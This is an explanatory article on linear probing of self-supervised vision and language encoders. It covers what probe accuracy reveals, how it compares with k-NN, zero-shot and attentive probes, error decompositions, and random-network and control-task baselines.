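# What linear probe accuracy shows about self-supervised features, and whether they can be used without labels

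## Frozen features, linear probes and zero-shot inference

In self-supervised learning, a neural network trains on unlabelled data using a task built from the data itself, such as predicting a missing part of an image or giving matching outputs for two crops of the same photograph. Researchers then keep the encoder, a network that turns an image or a stretch of text into a list of numbers, called its representation or features. To judge the features, they usually freeze the encoder's weights and train a very simple classifier, called a linear probe, on its output with labelled examples. The probe's accuracy, most often on the thousand object categories of the photo collection ImageNet, has become the standard score for self-supervised image encoders.

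Linear probes on self-supervised features are now highly accurate. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder of about 7 billion parameters trained on photographs without labels or captions. A linear probe on its frozen features correctly classifies 88.4% of ImageNet's validation images. Encoders trained on captioned images did only slightly better in the same comparison, at up to 89.3%.

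A linear probe on ImageNet learns from the training set's 1.28 million labelled photographs. Its accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the network worked out the categories by itself, or that anyone could now use those categories without labels. What does the accuracy show about the network's features, and what could someone without labels do with them?

### How networks learn without labels

Contrastive methods such as SimCLR (2020) make two randomly altered copies of each photograph and train a network to give the two copies similar features and different photographs dissimilar ones. Self-distillation does not compare different photographs. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced a self-distillation method called DINO, in which a "student" network receives large and small crops of an image and learns to match the output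 of a "teacher" network that receives only the large ones. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

The masked autoencoder (MAE) method hides about 70% of an image's patches and trains a network to reconstruct them from the rest (Marks, Knott and colleagues, 2024, *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*). Because the network reconstructs pixels, it has to reproduce texture and colour as well as objects.

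I-JEPA also predicts hidden parts of an image, but it predicts their features rather than their pixels. In *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*, Assran, Duval and colleagues give the network one large block of the image. The network then predicts the vectors that a second, slowly updated encoder produces for four other blocks. This is meant to keep unimportant pixel detail out of the target.

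Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write the last step as P(y | x) = softmax(emb(x)ᵀ unemb(y)), where emb(x) is the model's representation of the text so far and unemb(y) is a learned vector for the candidate token y. A language model therefore ends in a linear classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. This gives some reason to expect linear structure in the last layer, but it guarantees nothing about earlier layers. Lee and colleagues object to papers that stretch the theory to cover those layers.

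### From features to an answer

f(x) denotes the encoder's output on an input x. Most of the image encoders discussed here are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches, turn each patch into a vector, add one extra vector, and combine information across all the vectors through many layers. A 224×224-pixel picture cut into 16×16-pixel patches gives 196 patch tokens and a single class token, the extra vector, which gathers information from the whole image. The name "class token" comes from supervised models, but Caron and colleagues point out that in DINO no label is attached to it.

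This leaves open which of the encoder's outputs to use as f(x), so a probe score depends on both the encoder and that choice. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) is typical in reporting several scores for one encoder: one from a linear probe on the class token, one from a linear probe on the average of the patch tokens, and one from a non-linear "attentive" probe.

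A linear probe computes

softmax(W f(x) + b)

with f frozen. For K classes and d features, W is a table of K rows and d columns and b is a list of K numbers. Each row turns the features into one class's score by a weighted sum, and the softmax turns the K scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b on labelled examples and nothing else. With 768 features and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, W alone holds 768,000 numbers. When Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, they meant it for looking inside a network layer by layer, and they found that classes become easier to separate linearly as one goes deeper.

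Fine-tuning trains the encoder's weights on the labelled task as well as the classifier. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) reports 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear probe and 88.5% after fine-tuning, at the same image resolution.

A nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classifier has no weights to train. It encodes a set of labelled images, stores the resulting features, and gives a new image whichever label wins the vote among its k nearest neighbours. Caron and colleagues found that k = 20 worked best in most of their runs. A clustering algorithm such as k-means sorts inputs into unnamed groups by their features alone, and researchers use labels only afterwards, to score the groups.

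Zero-shot classification gets its names from text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned images, so that a picture and its caption land close to each other in one shared space. This is text alignment, and the resulting model is CLIP. To classify a picture, the user embeds a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a crane", and picks the class whose text embedding t_c has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors):

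p(c | x) = softmax over classes of s · cos(f(x), t_c)

where s is a scaling factor from training. With both vectors scaled to length one, the cosine is a plain weighted sum, so this is once more a linear classifier. The text encoder has written the rows of W, and no labelled picture went into them. On ImageNet, CLIP reaches 76.2% in this way. A linear classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, over CLIP's own image features, reaches 85.4%. The features held enough for the higher score all along, but the class names did not lead to the weights that would have extracted it.

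Radford and colleagues also give a good reason for scoring encoders with linear classifiers even though fine-tuning gets better results. Fine-tuning adapts the features to each dataset, so it can make up for what pre-training failed to learn and hide the failure. A linear classifier is much less able to do this.

These methods ask very different things of the person using them. Gadetsky, Jiang and Brbić (2024), in *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer*, sort them by the supervision that the new task requires: labelled examples for a linear probe, descriptions of the classes for zero-shot transfer, and only the number of classes for unsupervised transfer, which is where their own method, TURTLE, belongs. With fine-tuning and k-NN added, the levels look like this:

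| Method | Encoder's weights | Labelled examples of the task | Class descriptions | Number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | change | needed | not needed | known from the labels |
| Linear probe | frozen | needed, to fit W and b | not needed | known from the labels |
| k-NN | frozen | needed, as stored examples | not needed | known from the labels |
| Zero-shot classification | frozen | not needed | needed | known from the descriptions |
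| Unsupervised transfer | frozen | not needed | not needed | needed |

The levels count only what the new task requires. CLIP needs no labelled ImageNet examples, but its training used 400 million image-caption pairs. An encoder trained on images alone cannot be used zero-shot until it is connected to text, for instance by training a text encoder to match its frozen features, as Siméoni and colleagues do for DINOv3. Calling features "semantically usable" is therefore not very informative without naming the supervision that makes them so.

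### Two meanings of "without fine-tuning"

Oquab and colleagues set out to produce "features that work across image distributions and tasks without finetuning". They first test these features by training a linear probe, which is a classifier, on ImageNet's labels while the encoder's weights stay fixed. This fits their description because "without finetuning" normally means, in this literature, that the encoder's weights are not updated. A reader from outside the field could easily take it to mean that the features do the task with no supervision for it at all, but a linear probe is trained on labels for the task.

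Papers often use the phrase "without finetuning" for evaluations that still use labels. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) has a section headed "Linear probing without finetuning", where a logistic regression is trained on the fixed image features using labelled categories. Caron and colleagues also describe k-NN as working without finetuning, though every vote is a stored human label. In *LeVLJEPA* (2026), a paper on training with images and text, the linear probe is trained for 50 epochs, while the zero-shot test runs "without fitting any classifier".

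Using a frozen encoder can still involve a lot of training on top of it. For semantic segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel, Siméoni and colleagues keep DINOv3 frozen and train a decoder of 927 million parameters on three datasets with pixel-level labels. The result equals the best earlier system on the ADE20k benchmark. This is strong evidence that one frozen encoder can serve many tasks, which saves a lot of computation, but it is of little help to someone without pixel labels.

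Papers also use "zero-shot" in different senses. *Harnessing Self-Supervised Features for Art Classification* (2026) calls nearest-neighbour classification against a reference set "zero-shot KNN" because it needs no training. Araslanov, Sundermeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Featurising Pixels from Dynamic 3D Scenes with Linear In-Context Learners*, report "zero-shot" segmentation from a trained probe. They used CLIP's text embeddings of the class names as fixed classifier weights, fitted small projection layers on labelled pixels from some of the categories in COCO-Stuff (a set of annotated everyday photographs), and tested on 15 held-out categories. On the pixels of the held-out categories, they also trained the probe to give low probability to every category it had labels for, which hints at where the unseen categories are. The larger of the two models in this test reached 34.6% overlap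 between predicted and true regions on the seen categories and 22.7% on the unseen ones.

Araslanov and colleagues follow an established protocol here. Radford and colleagues note that zero-shot learning in computer vision usually meant generalising to unseen categories, and they widened the term to include unseen datasets. Still, scoring 22.7 with labelled pixels from neighbouring categories is a different achievement from getting a score using class names alone.

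### Five claims behind one score

Assran and colleagues call I-JEPA's features "highly semantic". Their leading evidence is a linear probe trained on the full labelled ImageNet training set, where their best model scores 81.1%. "Semantic" could mean several things here, and writers use probe scores to support at least five claims:

1. The information is present in the features.
2. It is linearly accessible: some linear classifier can recover it, given labels to find that classifier.
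3. The features group by meaning unaided, so that inputs of one kind already lie close together.
4. Words, or a direct comparison between two inputs, are enough to get at the information.
5. The model itself uses the information.

A high score on examples the probe has not seen is direct evidence that the information is present and linearly accessible. A low score is harder to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of models, notes that the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to extract it. Lee and colleagues give an example in which the result depended heavily on how the labels were defined, taken from work on a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black stones from white ones in the model's activations were only 62–75% accurate, while probes trained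 to tell "my" stones from "your" stones, from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99%. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other, so the information was present in both cases, but it was linearly accessible only in the second form.

Grouping is a stronger property than linear accessibility, because a linear probe can put heavy weight on a few useful features and ignore the rest, while k-NN uses the distances between feature vectors unchanged. In the comparison by Oquab and colleagues, a large MAE encoder and a much smaller DINO encoder have similar linear probe accuracy (76.6% and 79.2%), but their k-NN accuracy is 49.4% and 78.6%. Part of the gap between MAE's two scores may come from the scale of its features. Marks and colleagues compared 26 self-supervised models and found that normalising the features helped some of them a great deal, especially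 those trained by masking. After normalisation, the linear and k-NN rankings agreed almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.99). The rankings can agree even when there are large gaps in accuracy, and k-NN still relies on labels for its votes, so neither result settles whether a clustering algorithm would find the categories by itself.

An encoder with lower probe accuracy can also do better when its features are compared directly. SigLIP 2, an encoder trained on captioned images, has higher linear probe accuracy on ImageNet than DINOv3, 89.1% to 88.4%. But when Siméoni and colleagues used plain cosine similarity between class tokens to find other photographs of the same Oxford landmark, DINOv3 scored 60.7 and SigLIP 2 scored 25.1 (mean average precision, out of 100). Nobody could have predicted this retrieval result from the probe scores. It doesn't show that DINOv3's features are more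 "semantic", however, because recognising a particular building is a different task from naming a category.

A probe also doesn't show whether the model uses the information it decodes. A representation can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, and a probe will decode them just as well. Lee and colleagues cite a definition of linear representation that lists measuring a concept with a linear probe separately from changing it by adding a vector to the model's activations. Testing whether a model relies on a feature requires altering the feature and checking whether the output changes.

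## What a linear probe measures and what its labels supply

To train a linear probe on ImageNet, an evaluator first runs all 1.28 million training photographs through the frozen encoder. Each photograph becomes a vector of features, typically 1,024 numbers for the large vision transformers known as ViT-L. From this vector the probe computes 1,000 class probabilities, softmax(W f(x) + b). The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct class. Its gradient for the row of W that belongs to class c is

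(p_c − y_c) f(x)

where p_c is the probe's probability for class c, and y_c is 1 if the label is c and 0 otherwise. A step of gradient descent therefore adds a little of f(x) to the correct class's row and subtracts a little from every other row. The evaluator repeats this over the whole training set, often for 50 to 100 passes.

The encoder's weights never change, so it only has to process each photograph once. In *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023) stored the features of all ImageNet images before training probes on 169 encoders. Storing them cut the time for one probe from about 100 GPU hours to about 10 minutes. It also lowered accuracy by roughly one percentage point, because the probe could no longer train on freshly cropped and flipped versions of each photograph.

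### What the labels put in

A label that picks one class out of 1,000 carries at most log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits, so ImageNet's 1.28 million training labels carry up to 12.8 million bits. The probe uses these labels to fit 1,024 × 1,000 weights and 1,000 biases, about a million numbers. The labels can supply much less than 12.8 million bits of new information. If the features already group all the collies together, the five-hundredth collie label adds very little to what the first few dozen supplied.

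What the labels do with these weights is easiest to see at the start of training. Suppose W and b start at zero and the classes are equally common. The probe then gives every class a probability of 1/1,000, and one gradient step over the full training set moves class c's row in the direction

(mean of f(x) over class c) − (mean of f(x) over all images).

The labels determine which photographs go into the first mean. Later steps give more weight to photographs that the probe still misclassifies, but under plain gradient descent each row remains a weighted sum of training feature vectors, and the labels help to set the weights. If the same photographs were relabelled "indoors" and "outdoors", the same procedure would find a different direction in the same features. Because the labels determine the directions, the encoder only needs to produce features in which suitable directions exist. That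 is still a substantial result for training without labels, but it is much less than sorting the photographs into categories.

### Same probe accuracy, different distances

Suppose someone replaces every feature vector z with Az, where A is an invertible matrix, meaning that another matrix A⁻¹ undoes it. Any probe on the old features has an exact counterpart on the new ones, with weights WA⁻¹, because

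(WA⁻¹)(Az) + b = Wz + b.

The counterpart classifier gives every image the same scores, so the best linear classifier is exactly as accurate as before. But the distance between two images, |z₁ − z₂|, becomes |A(z₁ − z₂)|. Unless A only rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales the space, some pairs move apart relative to others. Nearest-neighbour classification and k-means clustering depend on these distances, and cosine matching depends on the angles, which also change.

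An example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose each image has two features. The first, u, is a nuisance such as brightness, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1,000 across images. The second, v, is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The evaluator has 100 labelled images, half of them cats.

The rule "cat if v is above zero" never makes a mistake, and a linear probe can find it from the 100 images. The line that separates the training cats from the training dogs with the widest margin is exactly v = 0, unless brightness alone happens to separate them, which is extremely unlikely.

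A 1-NN classifier, which uses the label of the single closest neighbour, fails here. Even in the crowded middle of the brightness range, the closest labelled image is typically about a dozen units away in u, whereas a cat and a dog differ by only 2 in v. Brightness therefore largely determines which neighbour is closest, and that neighbour's label is correct only about half the time. With two groups, k-means tries to minimise the average squared distance between images and their group's centre. Splitting bright from dark reduces this distance by about 640,000, while splitting cats from dogs reduces it by 1, so the algorithm returns a bright group and a dark group, each about half cats.

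Dividing u by 10,000, an invertible linear change, reduces its standard deviation to 0.1. The cats then form a tight clump around v = 1, and the dogs form another around v = −1.

| Method | Brightness spread of 1,000 | Brightness spread of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear rule | 100% | 100% |
| 1-NN, 100 labelled images | near 50% | 100% |
| k-means, two groups | near 50% | 100% |

Nothing in the unlabelled images identifies brightness as the nuisance. For someone sorting bright pictures from dark ones, the first scaling would be the good one and the second would ruin the clustering. Whether the encoder's scaling suits a task matters a great deal to anyone without labels, but the best linear probe's accuracy does not reflect it.

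The invariance is exact only for the best classifier with no penalty on large weights. Real probes often have such a penalty or stop training early, so they may never reach the very large weight that a useful feature with a tiny scale needs. This is probably why, in the comparison by Marks and colleagues, normalising the features raised probe scores so much for some encoders, such as SimSiam and MaskFeat, but did nothing for DINO, whose features already had a sensible scale.

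Real encoders also have nuisance directions. In *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations*, Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues (2026) looked for them in encoders that learn by filling in hidden patches. Such an encoder has to represent a patch's position as well as its content. They computed the principal components of the patch tokens, the directions along which the tokens vary most, and compared each component's response to ImageNet photographs with its response to synthetic noise. A component that responds the same way to both can't carry much information about what is in the picture. By the study's threshold, every masking-trained encoder tested had at least two such components, and the top two tracked horizontal and vertical position. DINO, which trains without masking, had none.

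They then damped these components with a fixed linear map. The map weakens the components without deleting them, so it is invertible and should not affect the accuracy of a good linear probe. As expected, linear probe accuracy on ImageNet changed by less than 0.1 points for all seven encoders. k-NN accuracy rose for every masking-trained encoder. The largest gain was for MAE on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, where accuracy rose from 16.4% to 19.1%.

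This comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast. The k-NN test let each patch vote separately, while the linear probe used the average of all patches, in which left and right largely cancel out. When k-NN also used the average, MAE gained only 0.27 points on ImageNet, compared with 0.03 for the linear probe. The effect is in the direction the algebra predicts, but it is tiny compared with the one in the toy example.

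Differences between encoders are larger. *Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised* (Gwilliam and Shrivastava, 2022) compared six self-supervised encoders that share one architecture, the convolutional network ResNet-50. The contrastive encoder MoCo ranked fourth by k-NN accuracy on ImageNet but first by k-means, at 38.3%. DeepCluster-v2 led on k-NN but came only third on k-means, even though it trains with clustering.

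### Fitting labels by chance

One might suspect that with 1,024 features some set of weights will fit any labels at all, in which case a high score is no achievement. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 when this is true. Take n points in d dimensions that don't happen to line up in any special way. The number of ways to label them with two classes so that a flat boundary through the origin separates the classes is

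C(n, d) = 2 · Σ (n − 1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1

out of 2ⁿ possible labellings. When n is no larger than d, the formula gives all 2ⁿ of them, and when n = 2d it gives exactly half. (A bias term counts as one extra dimension.) Beyond that the share collapses. With 1,024 dimensions and 3,072 points, fewer than one labelling in 10⁷⁰ is separable.

A linear probe can fit random labels when the dataset is small relative to the number of feature dimensions. A hospital with 1,000 labelled scans and a 1,024-dimensional encoder can train a probe to 100% accuracy on those scans, even if a coin toss assigned the labels. With the same encoder, ImageNet has more than 1,200 training images per dimension, so a probe could almost never separate random two-way labels perfectly.

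Cover's formula concerns training accuracy, but evaluators report accuracy on images the probe has not seen. A probe that has memorised 1,000 coin tosses will get about half of the next 1,000 right, since the old tosses carry no information about the new ones. Memorisation alone cannot explain 88% accuracy on unseen photographs in 1,000 categories. Dubois and colleagues describe the extreme case, an encoder that gives each input its own coordinate. A linear probe on these features fits its training labels perfectly but learns nothing that applies to other images.

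### Where a probe's errors come from

Training accuracy and held-out accuracy can come apart in this way, and Dubois and colleagues use the gap to split a probe's test error into four parts that add up to the total:

- **Approximation error** comes from the architecture. They estimate it by the training error of a supervised network of the same design, and it is close to zero for modern encoders.
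- **Usability error** is the extra training error of a linear probe on the self-supervised features. It is large when no linear rule fits the classes well.
- **Probe generalisation error** comes from the probe's limited supply of labels. They hold 50,000 training images back from the probe and measure how much worse it does on those. The encoder has seen these images and the probe has not.
- **Encoder generalisation error** is the further increase on the test set, which is new to both.

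Two of the 169 encoders illustrate this point. The SwAV encoder is a ResNet-50, four times the usual width, that learns by clustering crops of images. The MSN encoder is a ViT-L that learns to match a partly masked view of an image to a complete one.

| | SwAV | MSN |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Usability error | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| Probe generalisation error | 19.9 | 12.6 |
| Encoder generalisation error | 3.7 | 8.0 |
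| Accuracy with all labels | 76% | 74% |
| Accuracy with three labels per class | 37% | 63% |

SwAV's probe classifies nearly every training image correctly. Its features have 8,192 dimensions, so W has over eight million entries, and the feature space contains excellent directions for the ImageNet classes. Training on a million labels recovers these directions fairly well, but training on 3,000 does not. MSN's best directions are slightly worse but far easier to find from a few examples. Someone with three labelled photographs per class who picked an encoder by the standard score would choose SwAV and get accuracy 26 points lower than with MSN.

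Usability error used to be the largest part of the error. It shrank steadily between 2016 and 2019 among the best encoders of each year, and probe generalisation error has been the largest part in encoders since then. The main shortage is now of labels to locate the directions, and much less of the directions themselves. This counts in favour of the encoders, but it also means that features can be called "linearly accessible" even when nobody could extract the classes from them with a handful of labelled examples.

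Dimension explains a good part of the trade-off. In encoders that otherwise matched, more dimensions went with lower usability error and higher probe generalisation error. Changing which layers supply the features can move an encoder along this trade-off without retraining. For MUGS, a small self-supervised vision transformer, joining the class tokens of the last four layers gives 1,536 features, and the last layer alone gives 384. With all labels, the longer vector scores 77.3% and the shorter one 77.0%. With three labels per class, the shorter vector scores 57.9% despite being less informative, compared with 49.6% for the longer one.

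Usability error is a training error, and by Cover's argument training error can fall just because the feature vectors have more dimensions. The encoder that gives every image its own coordinate would have zero usability error, so a low value is weak evidence that the features are organised by meaning. High accuracy from three examples per class is much better evidence, because three examples are enough only if members of a class resemble one another in directions that stand out.

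The estimates assume that the encoder was trained on the probe's training images, which is true for encoders trained on ImageNet and false for CLIP. Dubois and colleagues don't interpret their comparisons of design choices as causal, because they trained only 14 of the 169 encoders themselves and the others differ in many ways at once.

### Which output the probe reads

A standard probe takes only one vector as input, either the class token or the average of the patch tokens. This suits DINO, which applies its training loss to the class token. MAE's training doesn't require a summary of the whole image, so information about an object can stay in the patches that show it.

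An attentive probe learns where to look. It has one or more trainable query vectors q, and it gives patch i, with token x_i, the weight

a_i = softmax over patches of (q · x_i)

and then passes the weighted average of the patch tokens to a linear classifier, usually after a further linear map. Averaging with fixed weights would keep the whole probe linear. Here the weights depend on the image, so the probe as a whole isn't linear any more, and the labels now train the queries as well as the class directions.

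*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares the methods on the same encoders. The five encoders below are base-sized vision transformers (ViT-B/16, with 16-pixel patches) trained on ImageNet images. All except DINO use masking, and iBOT combines it with self-distillation.

| Encoder | k-NN | Linear probe | Attentive probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
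| MAE | 46.1 | 67.7 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| SimMIM | 15.1 | 51.5 | 65.1 | 83.8 |
| DINO | 76.1 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| iBOT | 77.0 | 78.7 | 79.2 | 84.0 |
| BEiTv2 | 74.8 | 79.0 | 81.7 | 85.0 |

DINO beats MAE by 30 points on k-NN, nearly 10 on a linear probe and about 2 on an attentive probe, but is slightly behind after fine-tuning.

The attentive probe's advantage doesn't seem to come mainly from having more weights to fit, though it has 1.4 million to the linear probe's 0.8 million. A smaller attentive probe on MAE, with little more than 200,000 weights, still reached 70.3%, while the linear probe reached 67.7% with almost four times as many. The queries that contributed most to accuracy also concentrated on the object, which is consistent with the linear probe losing information in the pooling.

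The form of the probe can also reverse a comparison between training methods. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* reports linear probe scores of 52.4% for I-JEPA and 49.8% for MAE on small transformers, but with an attentive probe, MAE leads by 66.4% to 61.9%. In experiments by Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues, CAPI, which predicts cluster assignments for hidden patches, ranks sixth of seven encoders with a linear probe on averaged patches and third with an attentive probe.

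Language models show the same effect more strongly. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), probes were trained to predict the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions from its activations. A linear probe, which reads a single token's activations, was right 31.9% of the time. An attention probe, which can use the whole sequence of tokens, was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 28.2% for the same kind of probe trained on random labels. The information about the answer apparently sits at particular tokens, so the linear probe's accuracy alone would wrongly suggest that the activations contain almost none.

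Probe accuracy also depends on which layer supplies the features. Probes usually use the last layer, but it is also the closest to the pre-training task. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* points out that in an encoder that reconstructs pixels, features can become more abstract through the middle layers and then less abstract towards the end. Consistent with this, Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues found that the components that do not depend on image content grew stronger again in the last layers of most of the masking-trained encoders whose layers they examined. In MAE, these components were strong throughout.

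Published scores differ even when the encoder, dataset and type of probe are the same. For a linear probe on MAE's ViT-B/16, *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* gives 67.7%, *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* gives 67.2%, Dubois and colleagues get 66.0%, and Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues get 50.6%. Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues averaged the patches instead of using the class token, but that can't account for much of the gap, since averaging gives 66.7% under the recipe in *Attention, Please!*. Most of the 16-point difference presumably comes from how they trained the probe, such as the learning rate or whether they normalised the features. A difference of a point or two between encoders in different papers is therefore very weak evidence that one encoder is better.

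### What a low score leaves open

MAE is the standard example of an encoder that looks weak under a linear probe and strong after fine-tuning. The accuracy of its ViT-B/16 rises from 67.7% to 83.6%. Fine-tuning trains about 87 million weights on 1.28 million labels, and it can create features that the encoder never had. A network with random initial weights also becomes a good classifier if it trains on enough labels. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the information was already in MAE's features in a non-linear form, though people often take it as proof.

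The attentive probe is better evidence because it doesn't change the encoder. It gets MAE to 75.6%, so about half of the 16-point gap was information that the frozen patch tokens already held and the linear probe on the class token missed. The linear probe's 67.7% therefore understates how much information MAE's features contain. The other half of the gap might be information that an attentive probe can't read either, or it might be something that fine-tuning adds. These scores can't distinguish between the two.

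Researchers disagree somewhat about why MAE has such a large gap. Dubois and colleagues attribute it to the training objective. Reconstructing an image requires keeping information about it but does not encourage the model to store that information in a linear form, whereas contrastive training works directly on dot products between feature vectors. In their data, MAE's ViT-B has a usability error of 20.4 points, against 6.7 for DINO's when the probe reads only the last layer.

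Marks and colleagues attribute this to the architecture instead. Encoders that reconstruct images are mostly vision transformers, while many contrastive encoders are ResNets. In their plot of fine-tuning accuracy against linear probe accuracy, all the transformers fell on the side with relatively high fine-tuning accuracy. Two methods, DINO and MoCo-v3, were available in both architectures, and both moved to that side when a transformer replaced the ResNet.

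This shows that architecture matters, but architecture can't fully explain the gap between linear probe and fine-tuning accuracy. All five encoders in the table above have the same architecture, yet the gap is 5.5 points for DINO, 15.9 for MAE and 32.3 for SimMIM. The fine-tuning scores come from the original papers, whose different training recipes could shift a gap by a point or two but hardly by ten. Masking alone doesn't explain the large gaps either, since BEiTv2 also trains by masking and its gap is only 6 points. The two encoders with large gaps, MAE and SimMIM, are the two that reconstruct raw pixels.

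MAE's gap also shrinks as the model grows, from 33 points for a small transformer to 10 for a large one, so the method alone does not explain the gap.

### Predicting performance on other tasks

Few people need to classify ImageNet, so the score is useful mainly if it predicts how encoders will do elsewhere. It predicts their ranking on other classification datasets fairly well. Marks and colleagues compared the ImageNet ranking of their 26 encoders with the rankings on eleven other datasets. The linear probe was the best single predictor on average, with a rank correlation of 0.85, and k-NN was almost as good at 0.84. When the new dataset had different categories from ImageNet, such as bird species, the linear probe's ImageNet ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the k-NN ranking on the new dataset. The linear probe was a worse predictor when the categories stayed the same and the visual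 style changed.

The correlations only help predict how encoders will rank on a new dataset. Accuracy on fine-grained sets such as bird species can be far below the ImageNet figure even when the ranking hardly changes, so an 80% score on ImageNet is no reason to expect 80% on birds. Someone who plans to fine-tune on the new dataset gets a better forecast from fine-tuning on a tenth of ImageNet's labels than from a linear probe.

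All of these datasets test category naming, and the predictions are worse for other kinds of tasks. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* also includes results on VTAB, a suite of small transfer tasks with a group of "structured" problems such as counting objects or estimating their distance. On ImageNet, a linear probe scores 85.4% on DINOv2's ViT-L and 75.5% on MAE's. On the structured tasks, MAE leads by 45.4% to 42.5%, plausibly because these tasks depend on where things are in the picture. Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues treat position as noise, which it is for naming a species, but a probe can use it to judge an object's distance or orientation.

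## How much accuracy a probe can reach without learned features

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of probing in language research, uses the example of a probe with 87.8% test accuracy to ask what a probe score should be compared with. Always guessing the most common label is a very weak baseline. Even before training, the network's architecture and the input can help a probe, and the probe can learn a good deal from its own labels. Researchers therefore use two stronger baselines. Probing an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, shows how well the probe does without learned features. Training the probe on a task with random labels shows how much it can learn by itself.

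### Untrained networks

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio put probes at every stage of a small convolutional network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the untrained network, whose weights were random, the probes' test error fell from 8% at the input to 2% at the later layers.

Random weights can help because the network has non-linear steps. A convolution only computes weighted sums, so a linear probe after it can do no more than a linear probe on the pixels. The biggest drop in error came at the first ReLU, a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, if two inputs a and b are each +1 or −1, and the label is "same" or "different", no straight line separates the two labels. But ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) equals 2 when a and b match and 0 when they differ, so a linear probe on these two units gets every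 case right. A layer with enough random units also makes the labels separable, and the probe uses its training labels to find the right combination of units.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this baseline into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis still found brain regions that "responded". To run the test, a researcher trains a probe on the real network, then gives the network new random weights B times and trains a fresh probe each time. The p-value is

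p = (1 + number of random networks whose probe does at least as well) / (B + 1)

With B = 100, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper applies the test to three tasks.

The first is sentiment, where the probes had to tell positive from negative in 1,000 sentences from film reviews. They used the average of the token vectors at each layer of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Every layer of the trained BERT did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than the 100 random networks. A random BERT still gives each word its own vector, so the average reflects which words occur, and a probe can learn from the labels that "terrible" suggests a negative sentence. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because a test on 1,000 sentences can easily miss a modest difference, and the trained network's advantage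 grew towards the later layers.

In the second task, probes predicted each word's part of speech in 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat the majority-class baseline. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but the random networks match or beat them because a linear probe can already read much of this information from the vectors for individual words, and random layers preserve it.

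The third task, predicting the latitude and longitude of places from their names, used a different language model, Pythia-160m. Here the random networks kept the trained word vectors, and only the layers above them got random weights. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers did better, and in the final ones the advantage was about 25 standard deviations of the random networks' scores.

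The gain over a randomised baseline reflects only the training of the weights that were randomised. In the geography test, the 45% counts as part of the baseline, although the model had to learn those word vectors. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, put an untrained recurrent network on top of the trained word vectors of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe on this network reached 96.3%, compared with 97.2% for ELMo's best trained layer. On the same task, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, randomised all the weights of the language model GPT-2, including its word vectors, and linear probe accuracy fell from 89.6% to 38.8%. The two studies used different texts and models, but the word vectors probably explain most of the difference between their results.

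*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests comparisons that take less compute, such as randomly rotating a layer's features. This comparison is useless for a linear probe on that same layer, because a rotation is an invertible linear map and so leaves the best probe's accuracy unchanged.

### Random labels that only the probe could have learned

Hewitt and Liang built their control task for part-of-speech tagging as follows:

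1. Take a text in which every word has a part-of-speech tag. They used the Penn Treebank, which has 45 tags.
2. List every distinct word in the text, and draw one tag at random for each. Common tags come up more often, so the random labels have about the same frequencies as the real ones.
3. Relabel the text. If "dog" drew "adverb", it is an adverb in every sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same frozen features with these labels, and test it on new sentences.
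5. Subtract this accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

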